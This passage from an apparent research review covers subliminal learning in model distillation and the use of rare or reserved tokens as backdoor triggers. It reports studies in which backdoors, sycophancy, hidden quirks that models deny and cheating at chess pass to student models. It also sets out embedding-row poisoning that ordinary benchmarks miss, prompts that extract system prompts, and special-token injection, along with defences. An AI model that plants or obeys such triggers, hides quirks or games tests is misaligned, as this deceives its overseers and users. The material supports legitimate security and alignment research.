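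Probabilities also understate the effect of the random heads. If the token started near 0.00007, as in the main Pythia experiment, its logit had to rise by about 6.6 relative to the other tokens to reach a probability of 0.048, and would have had to rise by about 9.7 to reach 0.53. By the same calculation, a probability of 0.016 corresponds to a rise of 5.4, so a different base would have weakened the transfer without preventing it.

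This is stronger evidence about unused outputs than the masked-token results, because the random rows had no words attached and no trained neighbours. However, Madl used one pretrained model, added the rows for the experiment, and gave the student nothing else to match. A model's own padding logits would come closest to this setup if a student were distilled on raw logits with the padding left in.

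### Number lists and entangled tokens

The best-known form of subliminal learning uses a different set-up. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student model trains on them. As Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog, the researchers filter out explicit references to the trait before training. The student trains only on text, so an output that the teacher never samples can't appear in the student's data.

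Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that entangled tokens explain this transfer. On their account, an instruction to love owls raises the probability of both "owl" and an entangled number such as "087". The number then appears more often in the lists, so the student learns to give it a higher probability, which also raises the probability of "owl".

They found that the numbers linked to most animals did appear more often in those animals' lists. They also skipped the training and told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved the number 23, which raised its probability of naming cats as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals. In a test with GPT-4.1 nano, they stopped the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, and the success rate of the owl transfer fell from 60% to about 28%. Unlikely numbers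 therefore seem to carry some of the signal, but not all of it.

Zur and colleagues attribute the entanglement to the softmax bottleneck, in which some output rows have to share directions because there are far more tokens than hidden dimensions. Later measurements give this explanation only weak support. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested whether the similarity between a number's and an animal's output rows predicts how strongly a prompt about the number promotes the animal. Over 18 animals and 1,110 numbers, the average correlation was 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into single digits, showed no positive relationship when Velmurugan scored every digit.

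Velmurugan also found that the prompt's effect can be determined long before the output head. Halfway through the 70B model, copying the hidden vector at the answer position from one number prompt into another largely decided which animal the model favoured. The same swap had almost no effect in the 8B model. These tests used already trained models, so they show how such prompts work but not how a student learns from number lists.

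The bottleneck doesn't explain the size of Madl's effect either. Larger Pythia models have wider hidden states with the same vocabulary, so their rows should interfere less. But masked-token transfer rose from about 0.02 at 70 million parameters to 0.65 at 1.4 billion and was still 0.57 at 6.9 billion. "Seven" and "eight" probably have similar rows because the model treats them similarly, rather than because the hidden state has too few dimensions to keep them apart.

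### Divergence tokens

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, instead located the signal in divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. For example, a teacher that loves cats and one that loves owls might write almost all the same digits in a list, but one would write a 6 where the other would write a 7.

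Schrodi and colleagues left these positions out of the loss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as mostly removing the transfer, while *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as eliminating the effect.

A calculation in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why so few positions might matter. For a number list $r$ written in response to a prompt $p$, the preference gap is

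$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid \text{trait}, p) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral}, p)$$

where "trait" and "neutral" are two instructions to the same model. (Liu and colleagues average the second term over several neutral instructions.) Over lists that the teacher writes with the trait instruction, the average gap is the KL divergence between the two distributions, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the lists at all. The log-probability of a list is a sum over its positions. A position where both instructions give the same probabilities adds nothing to the gap, and the whole signal comes from the others.

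A single list has little effect. Liu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 between a list's gap and the change that one training step on it produced. They also sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total change was 0.77 to 0.85. Grouping removes much of the noise, so the two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with a signal that builds up over many small updates.

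### Where the accounts conflict

Zur and colleagues disagree with Schrodi and colleagues about the same set-up. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer when they restricted training to tokens that were not entangled with the animal. Madl adds that transfer also survived when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, so the student never saw the unlikely numbers. Both results are evidence that transfer doesn't require entangled numbers, though such numbers may still add to the effect, as the sampling test with GPT-4.1 nano suggests.

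Madl's results don't settle this dispute because they come from a different setup. The masked-token student is trained on the teacher's changed probabilities for "eight" and "nine", whereas the student of an owl-loving teacher is trained only on numbers, none of which is close in meaning to "owl".

To test whether similar rows can carry a preference through number lists, Madl gave teachers a favourite digit and trained students on lists with that digit masked. The students' probability for the digit rose to 0.017, about 110 times its starting value, and making the digit's row orthogonal to its neighbours brought it down to zero. This shows that similar rows can carry such a preference. But the preference was for a number, and 36 of the digit's 40 nearest neighbours were number tokens, so the test doesn't show that "087" carries a preference for owls. Madl accepts that divergence tokens may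 carry most of the signal for preferences like that one.

The difference in construction also explains why masked tokens pass between unrelated models while preferences in number lists mostly don't. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces the number-list effect to a steering vector. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its lists eliminated nearly all of the transfer. The vector's effect on numbers is specific to each model. For example, a vector taken from OLMo-3-7B made Qwen's lists harder for OLMo to predict. By contrast, a higher probability for "eight" has much the same meaning in any model that has learned the word.

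Nief and colleagues argue that number-list transfer is a side effect of LoRA. In their tests, it peaked at an intermediate size of the added matrices and vanished when they trained all the weights. Two other studies count against this as a general rule. Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full fine-tuning, and so did *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which used teachers with a vector added to their activations instead of an instruction. Madl's main students also trained all their weights, so masked-token transfer doesn't depend on LoRA. Neither kind of transfer needs changes to the output head. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual number-list training leaves the head frozen, and Madl froze it in one of the control experiments.

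Number lists may pass on something closer to a raised word probability than to an attitude. Amjith and colleagues trained students on number lists from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named cats in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

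## Can skills and backdoors pass through such training signals?

In distillation experiments from October 2026, student models partly learned a made-up numerical function and a backdoor from text that mentioned neither. They learned these mostly by matching the teacher's probabilities for a few dozen ordinary tokens. None of the experiments in this section tested reserved tokens or padding rows, so their results apply to padding only by analogy.

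### A skill that no prompt could supply

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, needed a skill that no model could have picked up in pretraining. They built a tiny neural network with 420 random parameters, which turns four whole numbers into four others. They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 50,000 of its input-output pairs. On new inputs, this teacher reached an $R^2$ of 0.92, meaning that it explained 92% of the variance in the outputs. The transfer worked as follows:

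1. The teacher continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 everyday instructions.
2. The researchers removed every example that contained a digit or a word from the task prompt.
3. At each position they took the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, deleted any that the filter would reject, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one.
4. A fresh copy of the base model learned to match those probabilities.

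This student reached an $R^2$ of 0.38. A second student, trained on the tokens the teacher had actually sampled, scored 0.00, no better than always giving the average answer. Both students always answered with four whole numbers, which the base model did only 0.1% of the time, so the sampled text passed on the answer format but not the function. A system prompt couldn't supply the function either, since even with 128 worked examples in the prompt, the base model did slightly worse than always giving the average answer.

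A linear formula fitted to the labelled pairs reaches 0.27, so the student had apparently learned some of the nonlinear part too. This was the best result from three random networks, and the students for the other two scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear fits. All three students beat the linear fit on one output that a linear formula handles badly. Some information about the function reached the student every time, but the evidence for the nonlinear part comes mostly from one network.

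Sampled text was enough to strengthen a skill the model already had. A teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and a student trained on these answers improved at counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. When both models used LoRA on their attention layers only, the student reached 59.8%. A student from a different model family did not improve.

### A backdoor in lists of numbers

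For the backdoor test, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They had this teacher continue lists of numbers and kept the 90,000 or so continuations most characteristic of it. They then trained students on these to match the teacher's probabilities for the 29 tokens that occur in such lists. Neither the text nor the targets could contain a name or a French word.

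The students answered in French after 23.5% of the female names from the teacher's training and 20.2% of new female names, but never after a male name or no name. The rate varied from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three runs, but in every run the students answered in French only after female names.

One experiment used a chess benchmark in which the model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. The researchers steered a teacher model to cheat and trained student models on lists of numbers it generated. The table compares the main results.

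| Behaviour | What the student matched | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random function ($R^2$) | Top-32 probabilities, filtered | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a linear fit |
| Letter counting | Sampled tokens | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the base model |
| French after a female name | Probabilities of 29 tokens | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% after a male name |
| Cheating at chess | Probabilities of 29 tokens | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% for the base model |

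A student can learn a trigger it never sees, probably because matching a few outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's, as it did in the digit network. Here, some of the weights that process lists of numbers probably also respond to names. Each position supplies at most 28 independent values, but as with the auxiliary logits, training on many inputs can make up for the small number of outputs.

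### Why probabilities carry more than samples

Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities for that token. Training on tokens sampled from the teacher produces the same push on average, so sampled text contains the same signal with added noise.

Suppose a hidden trait raises the teacher's probability of writing a 7 from 10% to 11%. A list of the teacher's probabilities shows the change directly. In $N$ sampled tokens, the share of 7s has random variation of about $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / N}$, so it takes 900 samples to reduce the noise to one percentage point, the size of the change. If the trait raises the probability only to 10.1%, it takes 90,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the change. Training on the same text for more epochs doesn't reduce the noise, because it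 adds no new samples.

This probably explains why the answer format, a much simpler regularity than the function, passed through sampled text when the function did not. It also fits another French experiment, which used sampled tokens and 4.5 million number lists, 50 times as many as before. French answers first appeared after about 3.4 million training examples, peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. The teacher and the LoRA settings also differed, so the factor of 50 is not a reliable measure of how much extra data sampling requires.

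A second advantage of probabilities is that the target for one input can reveal the teacher's answer to another. Suppose a teacher gives an input $(x_1, x_2)$ the score $2x_1 - 3x_2$ and assigns it to class A if the score is positive and to class B otherwise. A student trained on the scores for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are 2 and −3, can recover both weights and so correctly put $(1, 1)$, which scores −1, in B. A student trained only on the labels A and B might learn $3x_1 - 2x_2$, which fits both labels but puts $(1, 1)$ in A.

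Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, found this kind of leak in a language model too. They had a GPT-2 teacher memorize 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each with a random label out of 1,000, so there was no pattern to generalize from. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for 80% of the sequences then correctly labelled 65.2% of the rest, compared with 0.1% by chance.

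The leak depends on the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. A low temperature turns the probabilities into plain labels and destroys the extra information. Behrens and Zdeborová used a temperature of 20, which makes the differences among unlikely labels matter. It would also make padding matter, because a padding logit 30 below the top one normally has $e^{-30}$ times the top token's probability, but $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22 times, at that temperature. Distillation over the full vocabulary at a very high temperature could therefore give padding outputs a real influence, though nobody appears to have tested this.

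In smaller networks, setting the lowest probabilities to zero weakened the leak, and Behrens and Zdeborová suspected that keeping only the top few might block it. Dubiński and colleagues' results show that skills and backdoors can pass through such truncation. Truncation does exclude padding, because an output outside the top 32 never enters the target.

### Triggered refusals and hidden quirks

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared sampled text and probabilities as training signals. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then trained students on number lists or answers to everyday questions, with no triggered refusals, using either the sampled text or the teacher's 1,000 highest logits. The table averages results across four triggers and four student models.

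| Student's training | Refusals on triggered prompts |
|---|---|
| None (base models) | 2.2% |
| Sampled number lists | 2.1% |
| Sampled answers | 1.3% |
| Top-1,000 logits on number lists | 9.9% |
| Top-1,000 logits on answers | 31.0% |

The highest rate, 85.5%, came from a trigger made of the words "name", "difference" and "many", chosen because they were frequent in the training text. The teacher may therefore have shown parts of the backdoor directly. A list of 1,000 tokens can also include the opening words of a refusal. The French experiment is stronger evidence of hidden transfer because its 29 tokens rule out both possibilities.

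The failure with sampled text doesn't show that sampled text is safe. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 examples, whereas the French backdoor needed millions.

They also found that a teacher trained on benchmark questions could raise its students' scores through number lists. In the clearest case, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 50.0% to 56.3% on a science test, while a student of an ordinary teacher fell to 47.4%. But Qwen3-0.6B was smaller than its teacher and had different starting weights, which usually makes such transfer weak. Most results also come from a single run. On the harder GPQA test, the average gain of about three points amounts to six questions out of 198.

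A backdoor's behaviour sometimes passes to the student without its trigger. In the forum post *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, Sudarsh Kunnavakkam and a co-author trained Llama 3.1 8B to talk about owls when a prompt began with "mango". Students trained on this teacher's other answers mentioned owls more often, whether or not the prompt included the trigger. The teacher also sometimes talked about owls without the trigger, so the students may have learned from a backdoor that didn't fully depend on it.

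More complex traits can also pass through ordinary chat. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), the teachers were 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained to deny a secret quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Students learned to match the teachers' top 20 token probabilities, which had transferred more than sampled text in preliminary tests. When asked directly, the students admitted the quirk in 65% of answers at their best checkpoints, compared with 22% for the teachers. In a separate run on sampled text, removing every example that displayed the quirk made no significant difference. Prasanna and colleagues used sampled text in that run because probabilities might leak what the filter had removed.

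### A conditional behaviour in the hidden layers

Madl tested sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's factual claim whether or not it is true. A model that answers "yes" to everything would look sycophantic, so Madl subtracted the rise in agreement with true claims from the rise with false ones. The teacher was a version of Gemma-3-1B fine-tuned to agree. The student was trained to match the teacher's logits on new claims, with words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" masked.

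The student still acquired 0.63 of the teacher's effect. When Madl also masked the tokens with similar output rows, the figure fell only to 0.59, so similar rows can't be the main carrier of sycophancy. The same step had nearly eliminated the transfer of a preference for "seven".

To locate the carrier, Madl combined parts of the trained student with parts of the base model. There are two possible mixtures of output head and hidden state:

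$$W_{\text{base}}\, h_{\text{student}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_{\text{student}}\, h_{\text{base}}$$

The first model, which combined the student's hidden layers with the original head, was as sycophantic as the complete student. The second showed almost no sycophancy. As a check, Madl wrote a token preference directly into another model's head, and the swap gave the opposite result, as expected. The swap alone doesn't distinguish sycophancy from masked-token transfer, because a student's hidden layers also keep a preference for a masked word when joined to the original head. However, only the word preference depends on similar output rows.

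The result held in two model families and for the opposite habit of contradicting the user, with the student acquiring 0.49 to 0.69 of the teacher's effect. But the training prompts were factual claims, so the student was trained in the situation where the habit applies. The experiment therefore tests whether the habit transfers when the telltale words are left out, which is an easier test to pass than the French one with unrelated data. Even so, the audits that Madl tried did not detect the sycophancy.

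### Does transfer depend on LoRA and prompts?

Nief and colleagues, who attribute number-list transfer to LoRA, also found that it depends on the prompt. They used Qwen's standard system prompt when training a Qwen student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt. In similar cat and eagle students, switching off the LoRA matrices at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. With an empty system prompt, the effect depended on the chat-format markers instead, and it disappeared when the researchers left the markers out of both training and testing.

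The October experiments answer part of this objection. Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights of their students, so a backdoor can pass through logits without LoRA. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all their students, and their French result depended heavily on the settings. When they applied LoRA matrices of the same rank (size) to all layers instead of only the attention layers, the share of French answers never exceeded 1.0%. Letter counting and cheating did pass with LoRA on all layers.

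The French backdoor also worked with a new prompt wording (17.3%), and the chess students cheated in long games after training only on numbers, so the test prompt doesn't have to resemble the training prompt closely. But transfer may still depend on shared markers, because training and testing probably used the same chat format, which was enough for transfer in Nief and colleagues' experiments.

### Is the student copying a steering vector?

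*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that undoing the student's shift along a single direction removed over half of its acquired preference. Preferences for animals whose vector could not steer the model directly also didn't transfer. The paper does not claim that one vector explains everything.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found such copying only when a vector had created the teacher's preference. When a system prompt created it instead, students acquired the preference without reproducing the vector. This may be partly because the reference vector was derived from different prompts. But they also trained a single vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, and it did not reliably pass on the preference. The two studies mostly used different models, so the conflict is unresolved. Hadley and Gultepe also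 added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, which made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They conclude that accidental structure in the weights plays a key role, which would explain why teacher and student usually need the same base model.

Dubiński and colleagues tested the vector account by training the best steering vector they could find for each skill.

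| Test | Steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Random function, whole numbers ($R^2$) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Same inputs plus one half | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Same inputs written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

Even with the advantage of training on labelled examples, the vector performed worse than the student on unfamiliar inputs, so the student had learned something broader than this one vector. But the researchers added the vector only at one layer and at the prompt's last token, so several vectors at different layers might still match the student.

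The French and chess results are consistent with the steering-vector account. The teachers in the chess experiment and in the French experiment with sampled tokens were both steered models. A constant vector can produce a conditional behaviour because later layers combine it with information from the prompt, such as the presence of a female name.

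## Can reserved or untrained tokens serve as backdoor triggers?

An attacker can turn a token into a trigger by changing its row in the input embedding matrix. If the output head is untied from the input embeddings, this doesn't change the model's outputs on text without that token. A reserved token is an obvious choice because ordinary text almost never contains it, but nearly all the published experiments used rare words that anyone can type. The only known test with a truly reserved token was a single training run.

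### Why ordinary tests find nothing

A language model computes its output from the input rows of the tokens in the text. If $e_i$ is the input row of token $i$ and the text consists of the tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, then

$$\text{output} = f(e_{x_1}, \dots, e_{x_n})$$

If the text doesn't contain token $t$, then $e_t$ is not an input to $f$, and changing it can't change the output.

A benchmark of any size will therefore fail to detect the change if the token appears in neither its texts nor the model's answers. In Qwen3.5-9B, the attacker would have to alter only 4,096 of about nine billion parameters. If the output head is tied to the input embeddings, the change has some effect even when the token is absent, because it also alters the token's logit at every position.

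The output row $w_u$ of an unused token $u$ can similarly have no effect until it is triggered, but only approximately. The logit $w_u \cdot h$ stays low until the hidden state $h$ points towards $w_u$. Changing $w_u$ doesn't affect the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities, and their total probability falls only by as much as $u$'s rises.

Suppose an attacker replaces the textless row in the first toy model with $(-6, 4)$. For the hidden state $(2, 1)$, the textless token's logit is −8 and its probability is about 1 in 85,000. For $(1, 3)$, its logit is 6, compared with 5 for "moon" and 4 for "mat", and its probability is 66%. Sampling the token does no harm by itself. The token can affect later text only through its input row or through a program that reacts to it. No published backdoor appears to work this way.

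### Rare words in BERT

The early evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 Google language model that developers fine-tune to classify text. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted five rare strings, such as "cf" and "mn", as triggers in BERT before the victim fine-tuned it. They replaced the strings' input rows and adjusted the rest of the model. They chose rare strings because the row of a word that hardly occurs in the fine-tuning data gets almost no gradient, so fine-tuning is unlikely to overwrite it.

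*Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) used the same strings but changed a single row. The table shows results on film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and product reviews (Amazon). The last column gives the share of texts from other classes that the model put in the attacker's chosen class when they contained the trigger.

| Experiment | Accuracy of clean model | Accuracy of tampered model | Attack success |
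|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues, SST-2, after fine-tuning | 92.9% | 92.3% | 100% |
| One row, SST-2 | 92.55% | 92.55% | 100% |
| One row, IMDb | 93.58% | 93.57% | 99.24% |
| One row, Amazon | 97.03% | 97.00% | 100% |
| One row, SST-2, after fine-tuning | 92.66% | 92.43% | 100% |
| One row, IMDb, after fine-tuning | 93.40% | 93.47% | 98.84% |

The 0.01-point drop on IMDb amounts to two or three of the 25,000 test reviews and probably occurs because a few real reviews contain the trigger string. A reserved token would avoid even this small drop.

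The attack also worked when Yang, Li and colleagues had no reviews to train on and used only general text. It succeeded 100% of the time on SST-2, and accuracy was still 92.55%. When they retrained the whole model on the same text, accuracy fell to 62.39%, a drop users would probably notice.

Two other studies from this period involved special tokens, but neither used an unused one as a trigger. In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) inserted invisible characters into a word, which made the tokenizer replace it with the special token for unknown words. This trigger succeeded in 99.3 to 100% of cases on three review datasets. Unlike a reserved token, however, the unknown-word token also occurs in ordinary use. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained BERT so that whenever a trigger word appeared, it produced a fixed vector at the special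 token that classifiers read. Through that token, the trigger word affected whatever classifier a user later added.

### Current language models

In a model that writes text, a changed input row can work like a hidden instruction. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) changed the row of the rare token "é" in Llama 2, Mistral and two Vicuna models, all with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The trigger made Vicuna-7B produce a chosen false sentence word for word in 999 of 1,000 tests. Other planted rows made the models reveal their system prompts or answer requests they would normally refuse. On GLUE, a standard set of language tests, every tampered model scored exactly the same as its original.

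They describe this as leaving the model's weights unchanged, but the input row is made of weights, so an auditor with the original file could find the difference. Many users don't download the original. In March 2024, one user's compressed copy of Llama 2 had 248,317 downloads, against about 1.4 million for the official version. Compression changes every row slightly, so the auditor would have to look for an unusually large change rather than any change.

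*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tied several trigger words to one planted behaviour in BLOOM-7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The triggers were rare words, misspellings such as "gogle", and common words such as "report". On four classification datasets, they worked 100% of the time in every model, while accuracy on clean text was between 89% and 98%. Adding another trigger word took less than a second, whereas older methods needed minutes of retraining.

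EmbedX also changes weights outside the embedding matrix, so it can affect the model's output on prompts that contain no trigger. When Yan and colleagues used common words as triggers, about 1% of prompts without a trigger produced the attacker's output. In their comparison, a version of the 2021 single-row attack succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for EmbedX. The near-perfect single-row results on Vicuna suggest that this gap is due more to the particular method and settings than to a limit on what changing one row can do.

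*EmbedX* also claims that the backdoor resists further fine-tuning. It still worked every time after training on 2,000 additional examples and 87% of the time after 3,000. By then, however, accuracy on clean text had fallen from 96% to 48%, so this was not a realistic test of adapting a working model. Newer work still uses *EmbedX* as a reference point. For example, *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it as one of two representative word-trigger attacks.

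The one test with a truly reserved token comes from research on containing bad behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that mixed a useful trait with an unwanted one, such as dangerous medical advice. They trained the models to show the unwanted trait only if the prompt contained both a request for it and a password. In all six set-ups, the correct password brought out the trait much more strongly than any of twelve wrong or altered ones. Either the request or the password alone also had much less effect than the two together.

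In an additional test, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used a reserved token of Llama 3.1 as the password. They ran it with only one set-up and one random seed, so it is weak evidence about how reliably reserved tokens work as triggers. Still, there is little reason to expect them to work worse than rare words, since the network processes both kinds of token in the same way.

| Study | Trigger | What the researchers changed |
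|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Rare strings such as "cf" | Input rows and other weights |
| Yang, Li and colleagues | The same rare strings | One input row |
| Chen and colleagues | Invisible characters that produce the unknown-word token | Training data |
| Yang, Backes and colleagues | The rare token "é" | One input row |
| Yan and colleagues | Rare, misspelled and common words | Input rows and other weights |
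| Dymkiewicz and colleagues | A password, which was a reserved token in one run | LoRA matrices |

### Can a user type a reserved token?

A trigger is useful only if someone can get it into the prompt. Any text box accepts a rare word, but a reserved token can be typed only if the tokenizer converts its written name into its id. A padding row has no written name, so it can't be entered as text.

Most tokenizers search the text for the names of special tokens before they split the rest into ordinary pieces. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, tested 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded chat models. Every one turned some string in a user message into a control token, such as the marker that starts a new turn. The usual remedy is the setting "split_special_tokens", which is meant to make the tokenizer treat such names as plain text. With it on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still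 produced control tokens, mostly because the setting skips any token that the developer hasn't labelled as special. The share was 84.7% for Qwen's tokenizers and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

The audit covered only control tokens that the chat formats use. Reserved tokens that a developer lists in the same table should follow the same route, but Yang, Jang and Lim did not test them. Langlais and colleagues raise the same concern when they warn about prompt injection through unused special tokens, but they also give no experimental evidence for it.

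Typed tokens can also crash the software that runs the models. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the 2025 security conference Black Hat Europe, Ding, Xu and colleagues crashed several serving programs with text alone. When they typed the markers that normally surround a video, vLLM looked for a video that didn't exist and crashed. Similar messages crashed TensorRT-LLM and Ollama. The vLLM developers, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft fixed the problem, but the developers of four other programs had not responded.

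Ding and colleagues estimated that about 0% of open models turn on Hugging Face's built-in protection, and reported that serving programs fail to start when it is on. They also ran an automated search for more serious effects, such as leaks of other users' conversations, and found none. Their results show that special tokens can pass from a text box to the model, which is only one of the conditions for a backdoor. Fixing a crash doesn't necessarily stop the tokenizer from producing the token's id.

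Serving systems could delete special tokens from user messages, as Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest for users who are not authorised to use the password. This also deletes legitimate text, such as the markers in a programmer's question about them. Yang, Jang and Lim tested the effect with questions that required a model to copy, count or edit such markers. Accuracy was 8.5% with ordinary tokenization, 2.2% with deletion, and 59.9% with their own method, which keeps the characters but prevents the tokenizer from turning them into control ids. Accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

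The method prevents text from producing the ids of control tokens, just as text cannot produce the ids of padding rows, but it was only partly effective against forged chat turns. With a simple system message, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time under ordinary tokenization and 92.8% under the new method, because models also respond to text that resembles a turn marker. A planted input row should be easier to block, since the model uses that row only when it receives the exact token id.

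Neither method protects a service that accepts token ids directly from its customers, because a customer could send a padding row's id as a trigger. For a service that accepts only text, a padding trigger would need a tokenizer error like the one in Kimi-K3 or an edited tokenizer file, which the next section covers.

Blocking special tokens doesn't stop all backdoors. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the position of tokens in the input, so a prompt's length can activate the backdoor even if the prompt contains no unusual words or characters.

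### Fingerprints that prove ownership

A model's publisher could use the same mechanism to identify copies. The publisher plants a secret response to a rare token, then gives the token to a suspected copy and checks for the response. Yang, Backes and colleagues propose this under the name "fingerprint token". An under-trained token suits this because users rarely type it and an unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same response by chance.

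The rare-word attacks give some idea of how well such a fingerprint would survive fine-tuning. In BERT, planted rows still worked at least 98% of the time after three passes through new training data. If the token never occurs in the new data and the head is untied, only weight decay changes its input row. At the learning rate Kurita and colleagues used on SST-2 (0.00002) and a weight decay of 0.1, about 6,300 steps would shrink the row by about 1%. The greater risk is that the rest of the network changes until it no longer responds to the row as before. Long training on very different data could do this, so results from short BERT runs don't guarantee that a fingerprint in a large chat model will last.

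This kind of fingerprint offers little protection against a thief who expects it. The thief could overwrite the rows of all reserved and under-trained tokens with harmless values. With an untied head, this wouldn't affect any text without those tokens, for the same reason that planting the fingerprint didn't.

### Finding trigger tokens

Yang, Li and colleagues suggest checking a classifier for backdoor triggers by inserting each rare word into a small set of clean texts and looking for one that sends all of them to the same class. An auditor could extend this to reserved tokens and padding rows by supplying their ids directly. Testing each of Qwen3.5-9B's 243 padding rows with 100 prompts would take only 24,300 runs. However, a chat model has no fixed list of classes, so a planted behaviour may be hard to recognise. The check would also miss a trigger that works only when combined with a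 particular request.

Some filters check the text users submit for words that make a sentence less predictable. One such filter removed 99% of the triggers when Yang, Backes and colleagues used "é", but as few as 3% when they used phrases such as "Thanks."

Another method looks for trigger tokens during training. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a developer has unknowingly obtained training data in which an attacker has added triggers and changed the labels. A trigger always occurs with the attacker's label, so the updates to its input row add up, whereas the updates for a neutral word partly cancel because it occurs with different labels. If every update moved a row by one unit, 100 examples would move the trigger's row by 100 units but would typically move a neutral word's row by only about 10. When the researchers inserted the trigger without changing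 the labels, its row moved much less, which confirmed part of this explanation.

Their method has two stages:

1. Train only the input embeddings, which concentrates the change in the rows of the trigger tokens, and flag the rows that move furthest. Do this three times, with changes to the network or the data, to catch different kinds of trigger.
2. In each flagged row, replace the numbers that changed unusually much with those of the pad token, then fine-tune briefly on clean data.

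The threshold is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If this means 5% of the vocabulary, each round flags about 1,500 of BERT's 30,522 tokens. Many of these will be harmless words, so the second stage replaces only part of each row.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after treatment. The attacker had tampered with BERT's training data. The datasets cover film reviews (SST-2), offensive tweets (OLID) and news headlines (AG News).

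| Trigger | SST-2 | OLID | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% → 6% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 1% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% → 6% | 100% → 5% | 100% → 2% |
| Writing style | 55% → 7% | 52% → 5% | 74% → 11% |
| Sentence structure | 90% → 24% | 98% → 13% | 100% → 37% |

The method never lowered accuracy on clean text by more than 0.7 points. The remaining 6% attack success for rare-word triggers on SST-2 may be ordinary error rather than a backdoor, since the clean model of Yang, Li and colleagues also wrongly put about 9% of such reviews in the target class. When the attacker had altered only 0.7% of the training examples, the method reduced attack success from 92% to 7%, while six other defences left it between 38% and 97%. It works less well against triggers based on sentence structure, because no single token carries the trigger.

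The method has a more serious gap for reserved tokens, because Jiang and colleagues removed special tokens from the list of suspected tokens before they repaired the model. This makes sense for markers that occur in every input, but it would also protect a trigger that uses a reserved token. A developer could fix this by exempting only the markers that the chat format needs.

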